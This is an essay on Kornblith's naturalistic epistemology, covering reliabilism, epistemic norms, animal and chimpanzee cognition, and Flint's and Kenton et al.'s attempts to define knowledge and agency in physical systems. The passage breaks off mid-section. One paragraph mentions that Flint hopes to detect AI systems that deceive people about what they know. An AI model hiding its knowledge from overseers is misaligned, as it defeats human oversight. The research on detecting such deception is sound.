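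Conee and Feldman gave the classic statement of the problem in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism* (1998). According to Olsson, they ask for a rule that is principled, that makes a process reliable in roughly the cases where the belief seems justified, and that avoids other epistemic notions. A reliabilist cannot, for instance, choose whichever type gives the answer she wants, or define the right type as the one that makes good use of the evidence. Conee and Feldman thought that every proposal so far had failed and that reliabilism looked hopeless.

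One of those proposals, William Alston's, would suit Kornblith well. Alston suggested that one of the many classes a belief-forming process falls into is something like its natural kind. A person, similarly, belongs to the class of things that weigh more than ten pounds, but their natural kind is the human species. Conee and Feldman replied that a single process belongs to too many natural kinds. When a woman recognises a friend's face, the process is electrochemical, organic, perceptual and visual, and it is also a case of face recognition. Alston answered that the relevant kind is the most specific one that is psychologically real. Conee and Feldman objected that reliabilists had meant something much broader.

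In *Algorithm and Parameters* (2019), Lyons develops a more exact version of the idea that psychology fixes the type. An algorithm, in his sense, is a detailed procedure for getting from inputs to outputs. Parameters are psychological variables that systematically affect how the procedure runs, which might include how much attention a person is paying. The relevant type is the complete algorithm plus the values of all the parameters that made a causal difference.

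On this view, we cannot tell whether Rosa knows until we find out how her mind works. If she uses a single procedure for all her generalisations, with the same settings, the relevant figure is 42 per cent and she does not know. If she has a separate procedure for learning about animals, the relevant figure is 90 per cent and she does know. Psychologists may not yet be able to say which is true, but there is a fact for them to discover.

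Lyons accepts that his types are far removed from those of everyday psychology. That would be a serious drawback for an analysis of the everyday concept of reliability, but Kornblith is not offering one. The proposal does leave him with the problem of the environment, because identifying the psychological process does not settle where to measure its success. Henry's mind may run exactly the same algorithm, with the same parameters, among the façades as everywhere else, but the algorithm is right 5 per cent of the time there and nearly always right elsewhere.

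Olsson also turns to the psychology of the people who judge beliefs. He thinks Conee and Feldman's best argument is that people agree about who is justified but would not agree about whose belief-forming process is reliable. To test this, he proposes showing two groups about twenty filmed episodes in which somebody forms a belief. The first group would say whether each belief was justified, and the second whether it was formed reliably. If the second group gave scattered answers where the first agreed, Conee and Feldman would be right. Olsson expects the second group to agree more than that, because of findings about how people classify things. In the 1970s, for example, Eleanor Rosch and her colleagues found that people shown a picture of a dog tend to call it a dog, rather than an animal or a poodle.

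Agreement of this kind would help a philosopher who thinks reliabilism captures our ordinary concept of justification. It would do little for Kornblith, since people could agree about how to classify a process and still be wrong about its nature, as they once agreed that whales were fish. He needs something closer to Lyons's answer, which would apply to plovers even if nobody had ever watched one. *A dynamical perspective on the generality problem* takes a similar approach, looking for types in the believer's cognitive architecture and patterns of neural activity, while trying to keep what is right in everyday classifications.

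Other reliabilists deny that they have to provide a rule. Juan Comesaña has argued that evidentialism, the view that justification depends on a person's evidence, has a generality problem too. An evidentialist has to say when a belief is properly based on the evidence, which also depends on how the person formed it. *A defense of parrying responses to the generality problem* (2017) defends replies that try to deflect the problem without giving a theory of relevant types. These replies make the problem less damaging to reliabilism relative to its rivals, but they do not settle whether Rosa knows.

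Reliabilism has fared better than Conee and Feldman predicted. In *Reliabilism and its Rivals*, Beddor (2026) still counts it among the leading theories of justification, despite its well-known problems, and considers it promising to combine it with elements of evidentialism. Kornblith would find a combined theory harder to support with animal research. Ethologists can measure how often plovers are right about predators, but he would also have to show that the ethologists' explanations need to mention the plovers' evidence.

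### Why care about true belief?

Someone who learns that her belief is unjustified seems to have a reason to give it up. Critics of naturalism doubt that a scientific description of how people form beliefs could explain this. Quine answered that an epistemologist can tell people how to form true beliefs or make good predictions, just as an engineer can tell them how to build a bridge that will stand. Kornblith (1993), in *Epistemic Normativity*, finds this answer incomplete because Quine does not say why anyone should aim for truth.

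One possible source of the obligation to believe well is the meaning of words. Goldman held that to call a belief justified is to call it good in some way, and that a justified belief is, roughly, one that comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. It would follow from the meaning of "justified" that such processes are good. Kornblith objects with an example from Stephen Stich, in which another culture's words of praise for beliefs go with different standards from ours, and its members reason in ways that meet those standards. The meaning of our word gives us no reason to prefer our standards to theirs, whether philosophers discover that meaning by reflection or psychologists discover it by experiment.

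Kornblith thinks desires are a better source, because it is clear why people care about getting what they want. The simplest proposal is that people who want true beliefs should form their beliefs reliably. This makes the norm a hypothetical imperative, an instruction that applies only to people who meet some condition, such as having a certain goal. But some people may not care about truth for its own sake, and the norm would not apply to them. Kornblith doubts that there is any particular goal that everyone shares.

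Stich thinks people should judge their ways of thinking by how well they promote whatever those people value for its own sake, such as health or the happiness of their children. Kornblith objects that this leaves no separate epistemic standard. Believing something against the evidence would be worth doing if it brought about world peace, but it would still be an epistemic fault. Stich cannot say both things, because on his view everything the person values already counts towards the epistemic verdict.

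Kornblith's main argument against Stich uses the example of buying a toaster. To choose between two models, a buyer has to work out what would follow from buying each one, decide how much she values those results, and calculate which choice is better. Suppose she cares only about happiness, and her mind produces whatever beliefs would make her happiest. She will believe whatever she most enjoys believing about the toasters, even if it is wrong about which one burns the toast, and is then likely to choose badly even by her own standard. So a person who cares only about happiness still needs a mind that produces true beliefs, and so does someone who cares only about money or saving whales.

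In *Normativity and Natural Knowledge*, the fifth chapter of his book, Kornblith argues that anyone who wants anything has a reason to care about forming true beliefs. On his view, epistemic norms are hypothetical because they depend on having desires, but they apply to everyone because everyone has desires. He allows that other things matter besides truth, since even a perfectly accurate calculation is useless if it finishes after the shop has closed.

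### When a false belief is more useful

The argument is less convincing for beliefs that don't guide any choices. McGrath's *Kornblith on Epistemic Normativity* gives the example of a man who falsely believes, against the evidence, that he is the most popular person in his neighbourhood. Suppose the belief makes him happy and learning the truth would make him miserable. His beliefs about cars, cliffs and toasters are as accurate as anyone else's.

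Kornblith assumes that a mind designed to serve a person's interests would produce mostly false beliefs. This is doubtful, as McGrath points out, especially if Kornblith is right about how useful true beliefs are. The most useful mind might be accurate about nearly everything except where a false belief is flattering, like Martin's, or keeps a person on good terms with community leaders. The toaster argument does not show that Martin would be better off without his flattering belief.

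One reply is that false beliefs usually affect other decisions. Martin may order food for eighty people for a street party that only nine attend. Another reply, which McGrath suggests on Kornblith's behalf, is that people cannot adopt a policy of believing falsehoods only when it helps. Martin could hardly decide to make an exception for his popularity without first noticing that he is not popular. If people can only follow a policy of always aiming for accuracy or one of always thinking wishfully, accuracy is clearly better. McGrath thinks it is an empirical question whether people can mix the two. People often seem realistic about traffic and unrealistic about themselves, so Kornblith cannot simply assume that a mixture is impossible.

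Even if accuracy is the best general policy, this may not explain what is wrong with Martin's belief. McGrath describes a driver who always wears a seat belt and is moving her car a few feet, from the driveway to a quiet street. Because the habit is a good one, she has some reason to wear the belt, but a little discomfort could outweigh it. If she believes her cat is outside and then sees it asleep on the bookshelf, she has a very strong reason to give up the belief. That reason comes from seeing the cat, not from the benefits of a policy of believing what she sees. McGrath concludes that Kornblith has explained why people should want to be accurate in general, but not why evidence gives them reasons for or against particular beliefs.

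Kornblith could answer that there is less to explain than McGrath thinks. McGrath reports that in a 2015 paper Kornblith took seriously the idea that epistemologists could do without reasons and speak only of belief and knowledge. On that approach, Martin's belief is false and comes from an unreliable process, and there need be no further fact about what his evidence gives him reason to believe. But Kornblith's 1993 paper started from the observation that people have a reason to give up a belief when they learn it is unjustified. If he now drops such reasons, he no longer has to explain their source, but he also gives up part of what he set out to explain.

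### Does the argument assume that survival is good?

Berker's handout, *A Naturalistic Account of Intuitions*, criticises a different answer Kornblith gives to why knowledge is worth having, which is that reliably produced true beliefs help animals meet their biological needs. Berker objects that this answer relies on the judgements that meeting one's biological needs is worthwhile and that whatever serves a worthwhile end is worthwhile too. The answer seems to depend entirely on these judgements, and it is hard to see how Kornblith could support them without appealing to intuition. Berker adds that a science does not become a normative discipline because its product is worth having. For example, the science of making sweets does not establish what we ought to do, even though sweets are worth having.

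Kornblith's best reply to the first objection is the argument from desire, which does not assume that survival is good. A hunger striker has chosen to ignore a biological need, but she still needs to know whether her drink contains sugar. Her reason to want a true belief comes from her own aim. Kornblith could also accept the comparison with sweets and point out that confectioners give advice, such as how hot to boil sugar for toffee. That advice matters only to people who want toffee, whereas everybody has aims that depend on true beliefs.

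This reply still depends on the premise that desires give people reasons. McGrath mentions the philosopher Warren Quinn's example of a man who has an urge to turn on every radio he sees, though he gets no pleasure from it and has no further purpose. Many philosophers doubt that the urge gives him any reason to turn on a radio, and if they are right, it gives him no reason to find out where the radios are. McGrath suggests that Kornblith could start from aims that people have reason to hold. That would meet the objection, but Kornblith would then need an account of which aims those are, and Berker could again ask where that account comes from.

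The argument from desire is also in tension with Kornblith's later proposal that nature sets the standard of reliability for knowledge through the demands of survival, whatever people care about. McGrath replies that people can still ask why they should care about meeting that standard. The reliability needed for survival can also differ from the reliability people want. Somebody choosing a toaster may be content with a method that is right nine times out of ten, but would want a much better one for checking a parachute. A species could survive for a million years with a capacity too unreliable for checking parachutes.

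## Whether human and animal knowledge are one kind

Kornblith uses ethologists' studies of ravens and plovers to explain human knowledge, which is what most epistemologists want to understand. He does this because he thinks human knowledge is the same kind of thing as animal knowledge, and that philosophers have been talking about this kind all along. If he is wrong, a plover's knowledge of where a fox is might be reliably produced true belief, but a doctor's knowledge of measles could be something else.

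In *Reply to Bermudez and BonJour*, Kornblith (2006) accepts that the idea that human and animal knowledge are two kinds has some initial plausibility. He also accepts his critic José Bermúdez's complaint that philosophers on each side of such disputes choose different examples as the clear ones. He therefore tries to show that his opponents' theories cannot account for examples of human knowledge that those opponents regard as clear. This could show that a rival theory is wrong about people, but it would not alone show that people have the same kind of knowledge as plovers, since Kornblith's theory might be wrong about people too.

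### Reflection

According to Laurence BonJour, a belief is justified only if the person who holds it could find good reasons for it by reflecting. Philosophers call this view internalism, because the reasons must be accessible from inside the person's mind. BonJour also thinks that knowledge requires justification, so a plover that cannot reflect on its reasons does not have knowledge in his sense.

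Kornblith answers with psychological experiments. In one, people looked at several identical products and said which they preferred. They tended to choose the ones on the right, but when asked why, they said the product was better made, and many pointed to particular features. In similar market research, people used the same laundry detergent from packages of different colours and reported that some packages gave far better results. Kornblith says these people did what internalists recommend. They reflected and found ordinary reasons for their beliefs, which made them more confident in beliefs that were still mistaken.

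BonJour replies that careful people would notice that they formed the preference before they thought of the reasons. He adds that the reasons would fail under scrutiny, because the products did not differ. Kornblith points out that people in the experiments often failed to notice anything wrong even after a long time, and that nobody can discover by reflection alone that two products are identical. BonJour thinks there is a problem only if careful people would still miss the mistake given a longer but reasonable time. But someone who will find her mistake tomorrow has no hint of it today, so an internalist has to say that her belief is justified now.

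The experiments are good evidence against relying on reflection, but they are weaker evidence against the view that knowledge requires it. The product people preferred was not better, so internalists need not say that these people knew it was. Internalists could also treat reflection as a condition of knowledge without claiming that it improves accuracy, just as the law requires drivers to carry insurance even though insurance does not make them drive better. Kornblith would then ask why anyone should want this sort of justification, and internalists would need an answer other than accuracy.

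BonJour also worries about what happens when people lack such reasons. Suppose two psychologists each defend a conclusion by citing other things they believe, but only one of them is reasoning reliably. BonJour thinks that if neither can find out by reflection which one it is, neither can tell whether her conclusion is true. Kornblith replies that a person can tell whether something is true if her beliefs respond to it in the right way. Somebody with good eyesight can tell whether it is raining, even if she has never thought about how reliable her eyes are.

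He adds that nobody could meet BonJour's standard. BonJour concedes that people have no internalist reasons for trusting their memories, and almost all reasoning relies on memory. This argument works against BonJour, but an internalist with a lower standard could let people trust their memories until they have reason to doubt them.

Ernest Sosa allows that animals know things, but he distinguishes two kinds of knowledge. He thinks of knowledge as a successful exercise of skill. Animal knowledge is a skilled, direct response to the fact known. A person has reflective knowledge if she also understands how her belief fits with her other beliefs and how she came to hold it. A woman who recognises a friend across the street has animal knowledge that he is there. She has reflective knowledge if she also realises that the light is good and that she has known his face for years. Sosa regards reflective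 knowledge as the better kind.

In *On Reflection* (2012), Kornblith criticises the distinction by comparing it to one between "consultative knowledge", which a person has after checking with a range of friends, and the knowledge of somebody who has not checked. The situations differ, but they do not seem to involve different kinds of knowledge. He makes a similar point about sense organs in his reply to BonJour and Bermúdez. A bat may find a moth by its echo and a frog may find a fly by sight, yet each knows where its prey is. Kornblith sees reflection as one more way of reaching the same state, and not always a reliable one. He also argues that reflective knowledge could be superior only if reflection made beliefs more reliable, which he doubts.

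Timothy Perrine, in *Against Kornblith Against Reflective Knowledge*, defends Sosa. He accepts that people are bad at discovering which mental process produced a belief, but thinks reflection can help them anyway. A driver who knows nothing about engines can still notice an odd noise and take the car to a mechanic. Similarly, somebody who remembers how often John has been wrong can trust him less in future, and a reader of two newspapers can notice that they disagree and work out which is usually right. Sosa requires only this rough understanding of where a belief came from. Perrine admits that a few examples do not prove that reflection makes people more reliable overall, but they show that Kornblith has not proved the opposite.

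Reflection may also be valuable because it can make a person's beliefs more coherent and help her explain them to others, as the first astronomers with telescopes had to do when their colleagues were sceptical. Kornblith admits that reflection can have benefits, but says that the benefit comes from knowing other things, which does not improve the original belief. Perrine thinks it is arbitrary to judge a single belief by its reliability alone. In a Gettier case, for example, a belief from an extremely reliable source is true only by luck, and seems worse than ordinary knowledge from a slightly less reliable source.

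Perrine argues persuasively that reflection is valuable, but less persuasively that it produces another kind of knowledge. He says that Sosa does not have to recognise a new kind of knowledge for every way of forming beliefs, because reflection is a general skill that people can apply to what they see, remember or hear. But consulting friends is just as general, so by this test the knowledge it produces would also be a separate kind.

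Sosa might do better to look for a cluster of the sort Boyd describes. Perhaps people who understand where their beliefs come from can also explain them well and give them up when a source proves unreliable, and perhaps these abilities strengthen one another. Even then, reflective knowledge would be a kind of animal knowledge, as tigers are a kind of cat, because Sosa defines it as animal knowledge with something added.

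### Language and logic

Human knowledge can be animal knowledge plus reflection only if people and animals share the same kind of unreflective knowledge. Bermúdez (2006) argues in *Knowledge, Naturalism, and Cognitive Ethology* that they don't, because even the unreflective knowledge of people who have a language involves logical reasoning that is impossible for animals without one.

Bermúdez's argument, as Kornblith quotes it, starts from thoughts of the form "A or B". To think that her keys are in the drawer or in her coat, a woman has to understand that at least one of the two possibilities is true. She must therefore be able to think about whether a thought is true, and Bermúdez holds that this requires language. If he is right, a squirrel cannot think that a nut is under the oak or the beech, or conclude that it is under one because it is not under the other.

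Kornblith objects that Bermúdez asks too much. Young children use "or", and reason by eliminating possibilities, long before they have any concept of truth values. They are sensitive to the logical structure of their thoughts without thinking about that structure. Kornblith thinks the same is true of animals. Medieval philosophers spoke of "the syllogism of the dog" because a dog that chases an animal to a fork in the path will supposedly sniff one branch and, if it finds no scent, run down the other without sniffing.

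A traditional story about dogs is not much evidence, and the dog might simply avoid paths that have no scent. Jones and Call (2024), in *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) recognize that their guesses could be wrong*, ran a better test. Chimpanzees chose between two cups, one of which held food, and could then exchange their choice for a smaller but certain reward. They took it more often when they had not seen where the food went, which suggests that they realised their guess might be wrong. They also adjusted their behaviour when they learned what was in the other cup. An animal that merely avoided empty cups would have no reason to value its own cup more after seeing that the other was empty. Jones and Call conclude that an animal can reason by elimination without language.

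Bermúdez could say that chimpanzees do this in some other way, perhaps by picturing where the food might be. But then people and chimpanzees would reach the same conclusion from the same evidence by different means, like the bat and the frog. Bermúdez would have to explain why the difference matters more here. People can follow arguments that no animal could, such as the proof that there is no largest prime number. This lets them know more than animals do, but it doesn't show that their knowledge is of a different kind.

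### Chimpanzees that weigh evidence

In 2006, Kornblith agreed with his opponents that other animals apparently cannot reflect on their beliefs. *Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs* (Schleihauf, Sanford and colleagues, 2025) reports five experiments that challenge this assumption. Each experiment involved 15 to 23 chimpanzees at a sanctuary on Ngamba Island in Uganda.

In the first experiment, a chimpanzee received evidence that food was in one of two boxes and chose a box. It then received evidence for the other box and chose again. The strong evidence was a view into a box through a glass pane, and the weak evidence was a rattle when the experimenter shook a box. Chimpanzees that got the strong evidence first usually kept their choice, while those that got the weak evidence first usually switched.

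On some trials the researchers gave no second piece of evidence and the first choice counted, so that the chimpanzees would not treat it as a rehearsal. Projeto GAP's *Chimpanzees change their minds based on evidence, demonstrating, like us, rational thinking* (2025) describes this procedure and the second experiment, in which a sound was the stronger evidence. The chimpanzees heard peanuts rattling in a capsule in one box and saw traces of food behind the other. They gave more weight to the sound, so they were not just following a rule to trust sight over hearing.

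According to ScienceAlert, the next two experiments tested whether the chimpanzees kept track of weaker evidence. When the experimenter took away the box with the strongest evidence, the chimpanzees mostly chose a box with weak evidence over one with none. They were also more likely to change their minds after hearing a second piece of food drop into a box than after hearing the same piece rattle again.

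The fifth experiment tested whether chimpanzees would abandon a belief if they lost their reason for it. A chimpanzee might choose a box because it could see an apple through blurry glass, or because something inside rattled. The experimenter then revealed that the apple was a picture stuck to a screen, or took out a stone that could have made the noise. In the comparison trials, the screen was clear, or the experimenter took out a leaf, which would not have made the noise. Chimpanzees switched to the other box more often after seeing the picture or the stone than in the comparison trials.

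According to Nautilus' *Chimps Can Change Their Minds. Why Can’t We?* (2025), the chimpanzees made the rational choice two or three times as often as the irrational one. A conference abstract, *Rational Belief Revision in Chimpanzees* (2026), gives test results for the first, second and fifth experiments, and for a later one about disagreement:

| Experiment | Chimpanzees | Test of the predicted difference |
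|---|---:|---|
| Seeing into a box or hearing a rattle | 15 | χ² = 14.03, p < .001 |
| Hearing peanuts or seeing traces of food | 15 | χ² = 20.52, p < .001 |
| Discovering that the evidence was misleading | 22 | χ² = 16.27, p < .001 |
| Disagreeing with a competitor | 22 | z = 2.02, p = .043 |

Here p is the probability of a difference at least this large if the conditions had no effect on the chimpanzees. In the experiment about disagreement, a chimpanzee chose a box and then watched a competitor choose the other one. The chimpanzee changed its mind more often when only the competitor had evidence than when only the chimpanzee did. This result is much less secure than the others.

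Schleihauf and colleagues conclude that chimpanzees reflect on their evidence. Jan Engelmann, one of the researchers, says in Scientific American's *Chimps Can Weigh Evidence and Update Their Beliefs Like Humans Do* that the behaviour is very hard to explain otherwise. But there is a simpler explanation. A chimpanzee that hears a rattle and then sees a stone come out of the box can work out that the stone made the noise. It no longer has any reason to expect food there, so it tries the other box. The chimpanzee has to reason about what caused the noise, but this does not obviously require it to think about its own beliefs.

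In *Are Humans the Only Rational Animals?*, Melis and Monsó distinguish responding to reasons from responding to them reflectively. They think many animals clearly do the first. Kornblith has a particular reason to be careful about attributing the second to them, since he told Bermúdez that animals can be sensitive to logic without having thoughts about it. By the same reasoning, they could be sensitive to evidence without having thoughts about it.

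*Great apes and human children rationally monitor their decisions* reports that when apes and young children met new evidence that conflicted with the old and was equally strong, they looked again before deciding, and checked first where they had originally believed the reward to be. The paper interprets this as examining the reasons for a belief. This looks more like reflection than switching boxes does, though an animal with two equally likely places to search must check one of them first, whether or not it is reflecting.

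If chimpanzees reflect, BonJour and Kornblith were both wrong to suppose that reflection separates people from all other animals. This is less of a problem for Sosa, who could say that chimpanzees have reflective knowledge and plovers have only animal knowledge. The experiments are awkward for Bermúdez whether or not chimpanzees reflect, because animals without language gave up a conclusion when it lost its support. But he could point out that nobody knows what form the animals' thoughts take. Christopher Krupenye, who studies animal cognition at Johns Hopkins University and did not take part in the study, says it is unclear how animals could represent propositions without language.

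### Giving and asking for reasons

Hanna Schleihauf told Scientific American that people are special because "we give and ask for reasons". The philosopher Robert Brandom makes this practice central to his theory of knowledge. A parrot could learn to squawk "red" very reliably when it saw something red. On Brandom's view, it would not know that anything was red, because it would not understand that being red rules out being green and could not use the colour as a reason for anything else.

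According to Brandom, when we say that somebody knows something, we treat her as committed to a claim and entitled to it, and we endorse the claim ourselves. He thinks only creatures that can challenge and defend claims have such commitments and entitlements, which excludes plovers. But a plover differs somewhat from the parrot, because her response to a fox depends on where her nest is and whether the fox is following her.

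Kornblith says that accounts like Brandom's fail to explain even the examples of knowledge that their own defenders find clearest. For example, people in an imaginary village might defend their weather forecasts by quoting old verses. By local standards, anyone who quotes a suitable verse is entitled to her forecast, but the verses have nothing to do with the weather. Even when a forecast comes true and the neighbours agree with it, the forecaster does not seem to have known, because she lacks a reliable connection to the weather. So exchanging reasons is not enough for knowledge. Brandom could accept this and still insist that exchanging reasons is necessary, which the example does not disprove.

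According to Kusch and McKenna, in *The Genealogical Method in Epistemology*, Michael Williams thinks human knowledge is special because, in its mature form, it depends on an institution that holds people accountable for what they claim. If a doctor says that a drug is safe without checking the patient's allergies, others can blame her for negligence, but nobody can blame a plover for failing to check.

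People can be held accountable for their beliefs and plovers cannot, but this need not make human knowledge a different kind of thing. Speed is the same property in a driver and a cheetah, although only the driver can be fined for it. Williams could reply that accountability also affects what people believe, since a doctor who expects to be questioned will check more carefully. But if that is why accountability matters, Kornblith can treat it as another influence on how reliably people form their beliefs.

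### Flagging good informants

Edward Craig starts by asking what people need the concept of knowledge for. In *Knowledge and the State of Nature* (1990), he imagines a small community whose members cooperate and depend on one another for information. A woman who wants to know whether a tiger is coming needs a good informant, perhaps the man at the top of a tree. He must be honest, convincing, understandable, within reach and as likely to be right as her purposes require, and she must be able to recognise him as a good informant. Craig thinks the concept of knowledge developed from a concept for flagging such people.

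In Craig's account, the concept becomes less tied to one person's needs when people start to recommend informants to others. An informant whom anybody could trust, whatever was at stake, would have to be very reliable, and a demanding inquirer would also reject somebody who was right by luck. Craig presents this as a situation people still face rather than as history, and he tests the account by whether it explains how they use the word "knowledge" today.

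Craig also wrote that knowledge, unlike water, is "not a given phenomenon" but something people mark out with a concept they created. In a 2011 paper, Kornblith takes this to mean that knowledge is an artificial kind, like tables or monarchies. He objects that animals know things although they never pick out informants. He adds that natural kinds can have social roles, as gold does partly because it is naturally rare. And even if people constructed the concept of knowledge for social purposes, it does not follow that knowledge itself is social.

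Martin Kusch thinks Kornblith has read too much into one short passage. Kornblith accepts Boyd's theory, on which human interests help determine what counts as a natural kind in a given field, so a concept people created to meet a need can still pick out a natural kind. Kusch also sees Craig as an ally of naturalism, because Craig builds a simplified model and tests its predictions, much as scientists do.

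Craig's view of concepts, which Kusch and McKenna support, also answers the objection about animals. On this view, a concept can arise from a need without serving that need every time somebody uses it. Sailors may have picked out the Pole Star because they needed to find north, but an astronomer can study it without using it to navigate. Similarly, people could have developed the concept of knowledge to find informants, and then found that it also applied to animals such as squirrels.

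Craig's account might even help Kornblith, who has trouble explaining why the word "knowledge" should refer to reliably produced true belief. If people need a word for informants they can depend on, they have a reason to care about reliability. Craig can also explain why people don't count a belief as knowledge when it is true only by luck, which the animal research does not explain. But the need to identify informants is only one possible reason for having the concept. Other philosophers think people use it mainly to signal that an inquiry can stop, or to assure others that they can rely on a claim. Kusch and McKenna suggest it may have several functions, in which case the need for informants might not be enough to show that knowledge is mainly a matter of reliability.

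### Several kinds of knowledge

Andreas Stephens, in *A Pluralist Account of Knowledge as a Natural Kind*, looks at how neuroscientists use the category of knowledge. They usually locate knowledge in long-term memory, which they divide into procedural memory for skills, semantic memory for concepts and general facts, and episodic memory for particular events. These divisions help explain what happens when memory fails. Some people with amnesia have lost much of their memory for events but can still learn facts, though slowly and with difficulty. This suggests learning facts does not depend entirely on remembering events.

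Stephens argues that knowledge has an explanatory role in neuroscience, as it does in ethology, although long-term memory often contains errors. Ethologists explain why an ability is useful to an animal, while neuroscientists explain how it works. Kornblith himself told Bermúdez that the two fields need not compete, any more than physics and biology do. Stephens thinks that if both are good science, philosophers have no right to decide that only ethologists can say what knowledge is.

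Neuroscience and ethology are not just describing one category in different ways, because semantic memory includes false beliefs, which Kornblith would not count as knowledge. By contrast, a physiologist who explains how heart muscle contracts and a biologist who explains why animals have hearts ask different questions about the same thing, since they agree on which organs are hearts. If Kornblith replies that neuroscientists use the word "knowledge" loosely, his critics can say the same about ethologists.

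Sociologists of knowledge use a category even further from Kornblith's. They often count as knowledge whatever a community collectively accepts, because they want to explain how beliefs gain authority, whether or not the beliefs are true. Kusch points out that Boyd's theory allows natural kinds outside the natural sciences. Boyd counts capitalism and feudal economies as natural kinds because historians and social scientists need them in their explanations. By this standard, collectively accepted belief looks like a natural kind too.

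In their 2025 chapter, Kusch and McKenna urge Kornblith to accept many kinds of knowledge, including some that do not require truth and some that are relative to a community. For example, European doctors once agreed that bleeding a patient could cure a fever. In the sociologist's sense, this was knowledge in their community, though it is not in ours. The chapter appears in *Kornblith and His Critics*, which also includes a long reply by Kornblith.

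One defence is that reliable belief explains collective acceptance, just as the natural properties of gold help explain its social role. Kusch finds this inadequate. Reliable eyesight helps explain why doctors agree that a leg is broken, but not why they agreed about bloodletting.

Kornblith would do better to accept that collectively accepted belief is a real kind but deny that "knowledge" refers to it. Most people would say the doctors only thought they knew that bleeding cured fevers. If this is a clear case of ignorance, the word does not refer to the sociologist's category, and Kornblith avoids relativism about knowledge. He could still maintain that people and plovers share one kind of knowledge, but he would be relying on ordinary usage as well as ethology to show that epistemologists should study this kind.

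## Tests for knowledge and agency in physical systems

Ethologists who study plovers know where a plover's body ends and roughly what it needs. Someone who wants to know what a neural network has learned starts with less information, because training produces a long list of numbers that nobody can interpret just by reading them. Some AI researchers have therefore looked for tests of knowledge and agency that would work on any physical system. Like Kornblith, they want to study the phenomena themselves rather than the words for them, but most of them begin by proposing a definition.

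### Flint's four definitions of knowledge

In *The accumulation of knowledge*, a series of posts on the AI Alignment Forum, Alex Flint (2021) asks how anyone could test the claim that knowledge is accumulating in a particular region of a closed physical system. He allows himself only the physical facts, so he cannot start by assuming that the system contains people, computers or beliefs. He tries four definitions and finds a counterexample to each.

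The simplest test for knowledge is resemblance, under which a region accumulates knowledge if it comes to look more like its surroundings. This works for a sailor's paper map, which has the same shape as the coast, but fails for a map in a computer's memory, since a row of zeros and ones looks nothing like a coast.

Flint then tries mutual information, which measures how much you can learn about one thing by observing another. Suppose a crate is equally likely to be in any of the four corners of a room. Finding out which corner takes two yes-or-no questions. If a computer with a camera has stored the crate's position, someone who can read the computer's memory needs no questions, so the memory and the crate share two bits of mutual information. In general, the mutual information of A and B is H(A) + H(B) − H(A, B), where H, the entropy, is the average number of yes-or-no questions needed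 to identify something. Here the crate, the memory and the pair together each have an entropy of 2 bits, so the mutual information is 2 + 2 − 2 = 2 bits.

But light from the crate also falls on the computer's case and disturbs the electrons in it. Somebody who could measure every electron might work out where the crate is, so by this definition the case knows about the crate too. One reader of Flint's *Problems facing a correspondence theory of knowledge* (2021) was willing to accept a similar conclusion about a rock, provided we think of it as a collection of particles and not as an ordinary object. Flint replied that he wanted to know what an AI system could act on. He would worry if his robot vacuum cleaner understood human psychology, but he would worry less if it had only recorded videos of people, even if someone could learn psychology from them.

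The next definition counts information as knowledge only if it is stored in a digital abstraction layer. In computer memory, for example, engineers treat one range of voltages in a cell as a 1 and another as a 0, and they can predict the next ones and zeros from the current ones without knowing the exact voltages. This definition excludes information carried by the electrons in the computer's case. But a video camera that never stops recording stores far more information in this way than a person does, though the person understands more. In the comments on *Knowledge is not just digital abstraction layers*, Flint also concedes that the definition does not help with self-knowledge. A computer that gradually works out its own circuit diagram seems to be learning something, but any object shares as much information with itself at the beginning as at the end.

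Flint's last definition, in *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action* (2021), identifies knowledge by what it does. A go-kart with a camera approaches a right turn, and an experimenter swaps it for a left turn just before the kart arrives. The kart has already begun to steer right, so it takes the left turn worse than if it had been approaching a left turn from the start. Another kart drives straight until it hits a wall and then corrects itself, so the swap doesn't affect its performance. Flint suggests that the drop in performance measures how much the first kart had learned about the track. The second kart would still count as ignorant if it carried a hard drive full of sensor data, because it never uses the data.

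But suppose a ship's crew draws an accurate map of a coastline, and the ship sinks before anyone uses the map. No action depended on the map, so by this definition the crew accumulated no knowledge in drawing it. Flint finds that strange, and he ends the series without a definition that satisfies him.

### Flint's method

Flint is looking for a natural phenomenon, but he proceeds by definition and counterexample, much as epistemologists have since Gettier. He complained that philosophers who write about knowledge pay too much attention to words, yet his judgement about the sunken map is the same sort of intuition as theirs about Smith and the ten coins. If he had followed Kornblith's model of collecting rocks, he would have gathered maps, memories and textbooks, looked for a property that explained what they have in common, and been prepared to exclude the sunken map if it lacked that property.

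Flint has a better reason to keep the ship example. He hopes to detect AI systems that deceive people about what they know. If a robot vacuum cleaner is building a model of human psychology, he wants to find out before it acts on the model, so a test that depends on the action would come too late. He says that without practical goals, such investigations turn into "an endless maze of philosophical examples and counter-examples". We can use a practical goal to decide what a test should detect, but the goal gives us no reason to expect that everything the test detects shares an underlying nature, as samples of gold do.

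One could try to repair the definition by asking what would happen if somebody used the map. A sailor who relied on it would run aground if an experimenter secretly rearranged the coast. This fits Charlie Steiner's suggestion, in reply to Flint, that people count the map as knowledge because they expect maps to be readable. But then someone has to decide which readers count, since a physicist with perfect instruments could perhaps read the rock as a sailor reads a map.

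### Agents as systems that would adapt

In the go-kart test, the world changes without warning. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) asks what a system would do if it could find out about the change. It defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would change its policy (its rule for what to do in each situation) if its actions had different effects. A firm that learns that its customers have become more sensitive to price will probably set a different price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe will not grow if somebody widens the pipe, so it is not an agent.

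Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The cheese is in the right-hand square 90 per cent of the time and in the left-hand square otherwise. The mouse chooses a direction, but the floor is icy, so it moves the way it chose 75 per cent of the time and slips the other way 25 per cent of the time. If it chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and if it chooses left, its chance is 0.3, so it should choose right. It should choose left if somebody moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, or if the cheese stays where it was but the ice gets so bad that the mouse slips 75 per cent of the time.

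An ordinary causal diagram of the mouse example has an arrow from the mouse's choice to its position, and another from its position to whether it gets the cheese. Kenton and colleagues add a mechanism variable for each of these three variables, which sets how it depends on its causes. The mechanism for the mouse's position is how slippery the ice is, the mechanism for getting the cheese is how often the cheese is on each side, and the mechanism for the mouse's choice is its decision rule. Lifting the mouse into another square on a single trial changes its position, but the mouse learns nothing about the ice from this. If an experimenter makes the ice more slippery on every trial, the mouse can learn this and change its rule.

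Their procedure for finding agents works roughly as follows:

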